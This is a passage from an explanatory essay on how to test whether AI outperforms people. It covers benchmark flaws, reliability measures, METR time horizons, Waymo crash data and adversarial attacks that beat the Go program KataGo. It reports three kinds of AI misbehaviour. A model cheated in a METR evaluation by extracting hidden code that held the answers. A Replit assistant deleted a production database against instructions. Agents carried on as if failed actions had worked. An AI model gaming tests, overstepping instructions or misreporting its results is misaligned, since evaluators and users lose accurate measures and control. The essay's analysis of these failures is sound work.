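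On most SuperGLUE tasks, the people and the machines did not answer the same items. For one set of yes-or-no questions, the systems answered 3,245 and the people answered 100. The best system among the top five scored 92.4%, and the people scored 89.0%. With a random sample of 100 questions, the human score would typically be off by about three points through chance alone, which is nearly as large as the system's 3.4-point lead.

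Some of the official answers were wrong. In one reading exercise, the answer key accepted "Mass of the object" and rejected "The object's mass". On another question, the official answer was that a football player can be substituted twice, but the accompanying text was about team substitutions and did not support this. The researchers also asked 25 people at a conference to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, using six items from one of the tasks. Most of them disagreed with the key on three of the six. A careful reader loses points on items like these, while a system trained on similar data may have learned to predict the key's answers.

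The human scores had other problems. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and for some tasks nobody had reported it. On one task with two possible answers and undisclosed pay, people got 18.2% wrong. Some baselines were the majority vote of five people, while another was an average of individual scores, so "human performance" did not mean the same thing on every task.

Declerck and colleagues also collected evidence that systems often succeeded by using shortcuts. In several tests of language inference, a system could do surprisingly well after reading only the second sentence of each pair, because the people who wrote the items tended to use words such as "not" in contradictions. On a set of factual questions, a model called BART scored 76% on those it had seen in training, but below 2% on those where neither the question nor its answer had appeared in training.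 Its average score on a test would therefore depend heavily on how many of the questions it had seen before.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the language models of the day were superhuman, but that without properly designed comparisons they couldn't claim people were still better, either. Models have improved enormously since, so the audit is no guide to what current systems can do. But a regulator who commissions a human baseline could easily repeat most of the faults it found. Among other things, Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing each person's individual answers, so that anyone can recalculate the human score under a different rule. In a court case, both sides could then argue about the same data.

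### When both sides get full marks

A test can also be too easy to show a lead. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians, 7 of the 666 contestants had perfect scores. According to their companies, some AI systems did too. Those systems scored higher than about 99% of contestants and tied with the best seven. They would count as superhuman under a law that required an AI to match the best contestants, but no AI could pass under a law that required it to exceed them, because it can't score more than full marks.

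The AI and the seven students are not necessarily equally good at mathematics. Burden notes that two test-takers who both score 99% may have quite different abilities if the test can't separate people near the top. One might have solved the hardest problem in ten minutes while the other barely finished.

On two of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, the human baseline was 100%, so no system could have taken the lead on those. An AI's lead in points can't be larger than the gap between the human score and full marks. On the contracts, that gap is ten points for the average lawyer. If lawyers averaged 97%, a law that required a five-point lead could never apply.

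The usual remedy is harder or newer items. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and that its predecessor scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have seen those flaws before, so it built a version from flaws found between June and August 2026. On this version, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor 5.5%. The gap between the models grew from 21.5 points to 33.5, and neither was near the maximum score. These are comparisons between models, so a legal test would also need people to attempt the new items.

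Patwardhan and colleagues present blind comparison as another way to avoid the problem, since the experts can always say which of two excellent reports is better. A win rate can't exceed 100%, but they suggest replacing the human work with that of increasingly strong models. This keeps the test informative for developers but doesn't help a regulator, who needs to know how far the AI is ahead of people.

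### What the six-point lead establishes

Neither the lawyers nor the AI got full marks on the contracts, so the six-point lead is useful to the client. On similar contracts, checked under similar conditions, the client should expect the AI to make fewer than half as many errors as an average lawyer. That is a good reason to give the AI the next pile, provided the pile has about the same mixture of standard and unusual contracts.

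An AI with a higher average score can still be worse at some kinds of contract, as this one was at the unusual ones in the breakdown above. A client who knew this could give the AI the standard contracts and the lawyers the rest, and would then expect 96.4% correct, slightly more than the AI achieves alone. Nobody could work this out from the averages of 90% and 96%, so a regulator should probably ask for the scores on each kind of contract too.

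The average hides the AI's five severe failures, and it also doesn't show whether the AI makes the same mistakes in every run. An AI that misjudges the same forty contracts each time would score 96%, and so would one that misjudges a different forty each time.

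## Reliability when a task is repeated or has many steps

An AI that misjudges the same 40 of 1,000 contracts in every run is consistent, while one with a 96% chance of judging any contract correctly on each attempt is erratic. Nobody could tell the two apart after a single run.

The difference appears when someone runs the same contract repeatedly. The erratic AI has a 66% chance (0.96¹⁰) of getting a contract right ten times out of ten, while the steady AI does so on 96% of contracts. Most real systems fall somewhere between. If the AI in the earlier breakdown had a 99% chance on every standard contract and an 84% chance on every unusual one, it would still average 96%, and it would get ten out of ten on 76% of contracts. For a given average, this figure is lowest when every contract is equally difficult for the AI, and it rises as the mistakes are concentrated in fewer contracts.

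The client might do better with the erratic AI than with the steady one. If the erratic AI checks each contract three times and the majority answer is used, its accuracy rises to 99.5%, or about 5 errors instead of 40. This raises the price from $0.50 to $1.50 per contract. The three runs would also disagree on about 115 contracts, which the client could send to a lawyer. The steady AI would give the same answers in all three runs, including the same 40 mistakes. But its mistakes may follow a pattern. If all 40 were on leases, for example, the client could stop using it for leases.

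### Measuring repeated success

The usual measure of repeated success comes from *τ-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out work in several steps) on customer service for a shop and an airline. The measure, which researchers write as pass^k, is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, they run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate

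pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only successes. If the AI judged a contract correctly in nine runs out of ten, then for k = 5 the contract contributes 126/252, or 50%. Simply calculating 0.9⁵ would give 59%, and that shortcut tends to be too high when there are few runs.

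*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 507 simulated business requests, such as refunds, insurance claims and booking changes. A simulated customer answered the agent's questions, and software checked whether the agent had left the company's records in exactly the right state. Each model attempted each task twenty times.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success on all twenty | Second figure divided by first |
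|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 0.80 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.21 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are less than a point apart on a single attempt, but GPT-6 Astra reliably completes well over twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra is also eight points behind Claude Opus 5 on one attempt but almost level with it on twenty. Even Kimi K3 is far more consistent than a system with a 57.4% chance of success on every task, which would almost never succeed twenty times in a row.

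The last column divides repeated success by single-attempt success, a measure from *SEATauBench* (2026) that separates consistency from accuracy. By itself, it would be a poor test of whether an AI outperforms humans, because a system that solved the same 5% of tasks every time would score a perfect 1. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves, which is easier to interpret.

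Pass^k can only stay the same or fall as *k* rises, so a law that required "reliable" performance would need to state the number of runs. If retries are allowed, the score can only stay the same or rise. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts, eight times as many as it solved in all twenty.

### Tasks with many steps

Reliability also matters within a single attempt if the task has many steps. A system that gets each of twenty steps right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct a mistake, completes the whole task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). It would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time to complete the task 96% of the time.

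This compounding can make a small lead look large. A person who is right on 98% of steps completes 67% of the twenty-step tasks, so the AI's one-point lead per step becomes a fifteen-point lead per task. The size of the lead therefore depends on whether the examiner scores the steps or the finished work.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. A person who notices at step twelve that step seven was wrong can go back, but agents often fail to do this. In Li and colleagues' tests, about 80% of failures involved an agent that didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. Tasks of similar length also differed in difficulty. Retail and insurance tasks needed an average of 4.4 and 4.7 actions, respectively, but models completed 59% of the retail tasks and only 33% of the insurance ones.

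It is doubtful that copies of one model fail independently. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against estimating a system's reliability by simply multiplying the reliabilities of its parts. If agents tend to fail on the same tasks, a chain of them will complete more tasks than that multiplication gives, but a panel of agents that check each other will catch fewer mistakes than independent agents would.

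### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

The broadest study of the question so far is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026). It borrows ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which failures are dangerous, divides reliability into four dimensions, and defines twelve measures across them.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
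|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives small changes in conditions | Five rewordings of each instruction, simulated tool faults, changed data formats |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | A request to rate its own confidence after each task |
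| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | An AI judge that looked for violations, such as a wrong refund |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that have to browse the web and handle files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The study left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

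A task with success rate *p* scores (2p − 1)² for consistency of outcome. An agent that approves a refund in three of five runs scores 0.04 on that request. With enough runs, the erratic contract AI would score about 0.85 and the steady one exactly 1.

Over the two years of releases, accuracy rose substantially while the overall reliability score, which combines the first three dimensions, improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Progress was uneven across the dimensions:

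- Newer models were better at matching their stated confidence to their success rate, and they broke fewer rules.
- Consistency of outcome stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but to take them in a different order.
- Most models coped well with simulated tool failures, yet many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more. The formula may also contribute, because a model that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency, just like one that always succeeds. As models improve from failing most tasks to solving about half, their consistency could therefore fall. This makes the flat trend weaker evidence of stagnation than it appears, at least for this measure. The study used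 one harness per benchmark. It also set the models' randomness to zero where it could, which may have overstated how reliable they are in ordinary use.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure because current models are far from perfect, though they accept that a model that never fails is also perfectly consistent. They prefer an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, since its developers can find the cause and its users can avoid those tasks. This is a good argument for an agent that issues refunds, because a majority vote is no use once the money has been sent. It is weaker for the contracts, where a second and third opinion cost 50 cents each.

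### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure turns an AI's success rate into a length of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, defines the 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks the AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, usually in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks METR relies on estimates instead.
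2. The AI attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down in an S shape from 100% to 0%, to predict the AI's chance of success on tasks of each length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

We can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

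On the original task suite, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that *b* is about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about a third. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That is not a reliable estimate, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the success rate required. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

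The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher success rates. Both can be right, because the two horizons can grow at the same rate while the 80% horizon stays much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between them is 3.4 doublings. METR's horizons have recently doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, a legal threshold set at 80% success would take effect about fourteen months later than the same threshold at 50%.

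A system with a 50% success rate could also be either erratic or steady, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out. METR has published some evidence on this for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So it could reliably complete closer to a third of these tasks than half.

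*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Comparisons of 80% horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are unreliable because a slight improvement could move a model from one end of that range to the other.

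Measurements have become very uncertain for the strongest models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so its results gave little indication of where its ability ended. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite.

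When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
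| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust, and it judged from other evidence that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors. A regulator with a threshold of, say, 40 hours would have had to decide whether finding the answer key counts as doing the task.

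METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title also includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but were weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

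Work inside companies may be even harder. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that OpenAI's own 80% horizon on internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This supports his view that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can reliably do in practice, but four months of figures from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

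### How consistent are people?

An AI's 50% success rate doesn't show whether it is less reliable than people, because METR bases task lengths only on the times of people who succeeded. Suppose a task takes successful engineers five hours, but four engineers in ten give up or get it wrong. An AI that succeeds half the time would be only ten percentage points behind the engineers. If every engineer succeeded in five hours, the AI would be fifty points behind. Its time horizon would be the same in both cases.

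The choice of human participants also affects the horizon. METR's participants have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended leading universities, but they start each task without the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. For that reason, METR thinks its times are probably too long. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calls the human sample very small and biased.

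In OpenAI's GDPval study, pairs of expert judges agreed on only 71% of comparisons. This is some indirect evidence about human consistency, but it measures how often two experts agree rather than how often one expert would repeat a verdict. Testing the same person twice is difficult because a lawyer who sees a contract again a week later, for example, may remember the earlier answer, while a new run of the AI starts afresh.

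One alternative is to treat different lawyers as repeated runs. All twenty lawyers in the example checked every contract, so the τ-bench formula with n = 20 gives the chance that ten lawyers chosen at random would all judge a contract correctly. This chance depends on whether the lawyers make mistakes on the same contracts, which can't be determined from the 90% average.

| | Average score | Ten out of ten correct | Majority of three correct |
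|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic AI | 96% | 66% | 99.5% |
| Steady AI | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Lawyers who make independent mistakes | 90% | 35% | 97.2% |
| Lawyers who all make the same mistakes | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On this measure the erratic AI could be 31 points ahead of the lawyers or 24 points behind them, though its average score is six points higher than theirs in both cases. Showing that an AI is more reliable than people therefore requires the lawyers' individual answers, which is another reason to publish them.

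### Should "outperform" require high reliability?

The case for requiring consistency is strongest where the AI works alone. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, because no person is there to catch the failures. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency before deploying an agent. Clients expect consistency from human lawyers too. A lawyer who gave opposite advice on the same contract on different days would soon lose the client, even if the advice was right 96% of the time.

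However, a fixed bar such as 99% would hold the AI to a higher standard than the people it is compared with. None of the lawyers in the example comes close to 99%. An AI could make half as many errors as the best lawyer and still not count as outperforming any of them.

Requiring high reliability also suits some laws much better than others. It is cautious in a rule that permits the use of AI once it is good enough, such as the waiver rule in Senator Slotkin's bill, because the AI has to pass a harder test before anyone relies on it. In a ban on AI that outperforms humans, the same requirement is lenient, because the ban would take effect later. The ban could also miss systems that are dangerous even if they succeed only occasionally, such as those that break into computers.

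Developers could also exploit a reliability requirement in a ban. Rabanser and colleagues note that users can trade consistency for variety by changing the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. A developer could raise it during the test to fail the ten-out-of-ten criterion and avoid the ban, and customers could lower it afterwards. A ban would need to cover the most reliable setting available. The Sanders–Casar clause on systems that "can easily be modified" involves the same problem.

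For a ban, comparing the AI's repeated success with people's therefore seems better than setting a fixed level of reliability. Under a rule that required ten out of ten on at least 95% of contracts, the steady AI would count as outperforming the lawyers and the erratic one would not, however consistent the lawyers were. Under a rule that compared both sides over ten attempts, the erratic AI would count if the lawyers' mistakes were independent but not if they all made the same ones. The comparative rule needs more data, but it does test whether the AI outperforms people.

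## Rare, severe and deliberately provoked failures

The AI in the contract example makes fewer errors than the average lawyer (4% against 10%) but more often fails severely (0.5% against 0.2%), for example by clearing a contract that exposes the client to a ruinous claim. Which of them does better therefore depends on how many ordinary errors are as bad as one severe failure.

If that number is *w*, the average loss per contract, measured in ordinary errors, is

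average loss = ordinary error rate + w × severe failure rate

The AI's ordinary error rate is 3.5%, because half a point of its 4% consists of severe failures. The lawyers' is 9.8%.

| Weight of a severe failure | AI's average loss | Lawyers' average loss | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.100 | AI |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.106 | AI |
| 21 | 0.140 | 0.140 | Neither |
| 50 | 0.285 | 0.198 | Lawyers |

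The AI's rate of ordinary errors is 6.3 points lower than the human rate, but its rate of severe errors is 0.3 points higher. The AI therefore does better overall only if a severe error counts as less than 21 times as bad as an ordinary one (6.3 / 0.3 = 21). Ranking the two by accuracy alone implicitly counts both kinds of error equally.

### Who should set the weight?

The client could set the weight by working out what the errors cost. If an ordinary error means that a lawyer reads a harmless contract a second time for $60, then 21 such errors cost $1,260. A ruinous claim would surely cost more, so the client should prefer the lawyers, leaving aside the price of the checking. But the client's figure covers only the client's losses. If a bad contract bankrupts a company, its employees lose their jobs, and they had no say in who checked the contract. This is one reason to let a regulator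 set the weight.

The AI's developer shouldn't decide how much severe failures count. A developer who needs permission to sell the AI will want them to count for little, while one who wants to escape a ban on AIs that outperform humans will want them to count for a lot, so that the AI looks worse than the lawyers.

Researchers who build reliability measures have also had to choose weights. In the Princeton study of AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues gave rule violations of low, medium and high severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity weight. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks. On the contracts, weighting severe errors four times as heavily as minor ones would leave the AI well ahead.

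Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. They recommend treating any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. A rule for the contracts could likewise require the AI to have no more severe failures than the lawyers, whatever its other results. That rule needs no weight, and the AI in the example fails it. But an AI with no ordinary errors and a severe failure rate of 0.21% would also fail, although almost any client would prefer it to the lawyers. Someone would still have to decide which errors are severe.

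Some industries set a fixed limit on failures instead of comparing the machine with people. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and a standard for industrial safety systems whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000.

### Why rare failures are hard to measure

The weight of 21 is calculated as if both severe failure rates were known, but the evidence for the AI's rate is weak. Five severe failures in 1,000 contracts give a 95% confidence interval of 0.16% to 1.17% for its true rate. At the bottom of that range, the AI has fewer severe failures than the lawyers and does better at any weight. At the top, the lawyers do better at any weight above about 7. Even if the AI's true rate were the same as the lawyers', it would have five or more severe failures in about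 one such test in twenty. Running the AI again on the same contracts may not add much evidence, because it may make the same mistakes.

A test with no severe failures doesn't prove that the true rate is zero either. If an AI fails with probability *p* on each contract, and the failures are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* contracts without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that we can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

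(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To rule out a severe failure rate above the lawyers' 0.2%, the AI would have to check about 1,500 contracts without a severe failure.

Even an AI with a severe failure rate of 0.1%, half the lawyers' rate, would pass that test only 22% of the time, because it would have to get through 1,500 contracts without a severe failure. Allowing one severe failure in about 2,370 contracts would give the same confidence, but the AI would still pass only about 32% of the time. For the aviation target, the rule of three would require three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying, so test flights alone could not establish that rate.

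The evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues point out that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested, so developers should retest the affected parts whenever they change the model, its instructions or its tools. An AI company that updated its contract checker every month might need to test it on another 1,500 contracts each time.

Pan and colleagues describe a quicker method that engineers already use for other products, which is to design tests that make rare failures more likely. Suppose only 2% of the client's contracts contain the ruinous version of the clause. The AI clears such a contract in 0.5% of all cases, so it misses a quarter of them, while the lawyers miss a tenth. If the examiner gave both sides 300 contracts with the ruinous clause, we would expect the AI to miss 75 and the average lawyer to miss 30, which is a clear difference. If the AI caught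 the clause every time, 30 such contracts would be enough to show that it misses fewer than a tenth.

But the examiner has to know how often these contracts occur in practice to convert the result into a rate for ordinary work. Contracts written for the test might also be easier or harder to judge than real ones.

Reports of individual disasters can't replace such a test. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. To tell whether AI assistants do this more often than human engineers, we would need to know how many databases each had worked on. Pan and colleagues note that records of AI failures rarely include these totals, so we can't calculate failure rates from them.

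### Driverless cars

Driving is an exception, because public authorities in the United States record both crashes and miles driven. It is probably the task on which researchers have most thoroughly compared an AI's rare failures with people's.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes and regularly updates a comparison of its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human rate is for the same kinds of road in the same areas, with more weight given to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

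| Type of crash | Human-driven cars, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The last row is based on three Waymo crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. If we take the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, so more data on human drivers would hardly reduce it.

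Waymo has fewer crashes at every level of severity, so it comes out ahead however much weight we give to the serious ones. The contract AI doesn't have this advantage. The one gap in Waymo's comparison is that it counts deaths together with serious injuries, because Waymo hasn't driven enough miles in these areas to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor crashes are much more frequent than severe ones, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles.

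Waymo's lead also varies with the kind of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. It had 2 against 72 in crashes that involved only one vehicle, and 7 against 93 in crashes with pedestrians. The lead was smaller in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. It had 88 of these with injuries, against 169 for human drivers, a reduction of 48%. Other drivers may have caused many of them, since Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and in its 2020 data its cars almost never drove into the vehicle ahead. In head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, the difference (9 against 13) wasn't statistically significant.

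The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers by Waymo's researchers, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the kinds of crashes automated driving systems have, it found the largest reduction in crashes at intersections. An earlier paper, which covered 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-recorded crashes, which include many minor ones.

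### Objections to the human benchmark

Waymo is judging itself, but the crash reports are public because US regulators require them, and Waymo publishes the data others would need to repeat the calculation. The choices behind the benchmark deserve more attention.

People don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor contact. To correct for this, Waymo assumes that the police never hear of 32% of human injury crashes. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% comes from a national estimate and may not be right for these cities. It doesn't correct the human figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers a little.

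The unit also matters. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second number is the right comparison. Using the first would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Other differences are harder to correct. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the cities gets much snow. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data don't include the time of day. Waymo's cars can also request advice from a person at a remote centre in confusing situations, so the comparison is a fair test of the taxi service but not quite a test of the AI alone.

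Waymo's results also don't apply to driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars' crash rates in San Francisco with those of human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, but Cruise, a rival company, had significantly more. Both results came from early operations, with about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise.

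The most important objection is that the benchmark includes everyone on the road. Some drivers are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so an AI that beats the average of all drivers may still be worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it chose this group to measure how its cars change the current level of safety, and admits that this doesn't settle whether they are safe enough.

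According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The study also made a somewhat stricter comparison with people driving the newest cars, which have modern safety features, and found reductions of 86% and 90%. However, people who drive new cars aren't necessarily careful drivers.

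### "Careful and competent human drivers"

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a different benchmark. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at making roads in Great Britain safer with those vehicles than without them.

Waymo's comparison tests the second aim well but not the first, because it uses the average driver as its benchmark rather than a careful and competent one. The phrase "careful and competent" resembles the British definition of careless driving, which is driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that standard to one person's driving on one occasion, but it is much harder to say how often a careful and competent driver crashes, since nobody records which miles people drove carefully.

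In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo argued that comparing its system only with drivers at their worst would be too easy a test, and that the benchmark should reflect a "nominal safe driver". Some of its research uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. Waymo can't produce a crash rate for such drivers, however, because people move in and out of that state and mileage records don't show when.

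Comparing Waymo with careful and competent drivers instead of average ones might change the result. Suppose, purely for illustration, that careful and competent drivers have half as many crashes of every kind as the average driver. Over Waymo's mileage, they would have about 510 injury crashes, still far more than Waymo's 182. But they would have about 85 rear-end crashes to Waymo's 88, so Waymo would lose its lead in that category. Waymo could therefore meet a legal standard based only on the total but fail one that required it to be at least as safe in every type of crash.

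Simulation can provide some of the missing evidence on rare, severe failures. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulation included only crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, so it couldn't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

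### How amateurs beat the best Go programs

Nobody in these comparisons was trying to make the AI fail, but people who draft contracts may want the reader to miss a particular clause. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study of reliability, so an agent could do well on all twelve of their measures and still be easy to trick.

The clearest evidence on provoked failures comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's pieces. Programs had been beating the best human players since 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained an opponent on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the opponent's moves as training data, and let it check what KataGo would do in any position. The opponent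 therefore learned to beat KataGo specifically, rather than to play Go well.

Researchers trained an AI opponent that beat a version of the Go program KataGo, one that didn't look ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too early. After blocking that trick, they trained a second opponent, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Until just before the capture, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%.

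KataGo plays better the more positions it examines before each move, but even a very large search didn't protect it.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games played | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching ten million can take over an hour per move. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but the opponent was a weak player that lost to human amateurs.

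Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick from the recorded games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage, and he beat Leela Zero, another strong program. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* reported that he won 14 of 15 games, and quoted him as saying that a human would find the manoeuvre "easy to spot".

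KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post about the attack. To see whether a group of stones is in danger, a player counts the empty points next to it. Wu thinks KataGo learned to do this by passing partial counts from stone to stone. This works when the stones form a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the counts can keep circulating and include the same points several times. He estimated that large rings of this kind occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training put little pressure on KataGo to learn the correct method.

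### Attempts to repair the programs

KataGo's developers began to start some of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. When Wang and colleagues tested a retrained version with a small search, the old opponent won none of 50 games. By the rule of three, that would put its true win rate below about 6%. But after further training against the retrained program, the opponent won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo was searching much more deeply. The rule of three only works if future trials resemble past ones, which an attacker can prevent by changing its strategy.

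*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including the one KataGo's developers had used, and none of them stopped a newly trained opponent. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported the last figure below.

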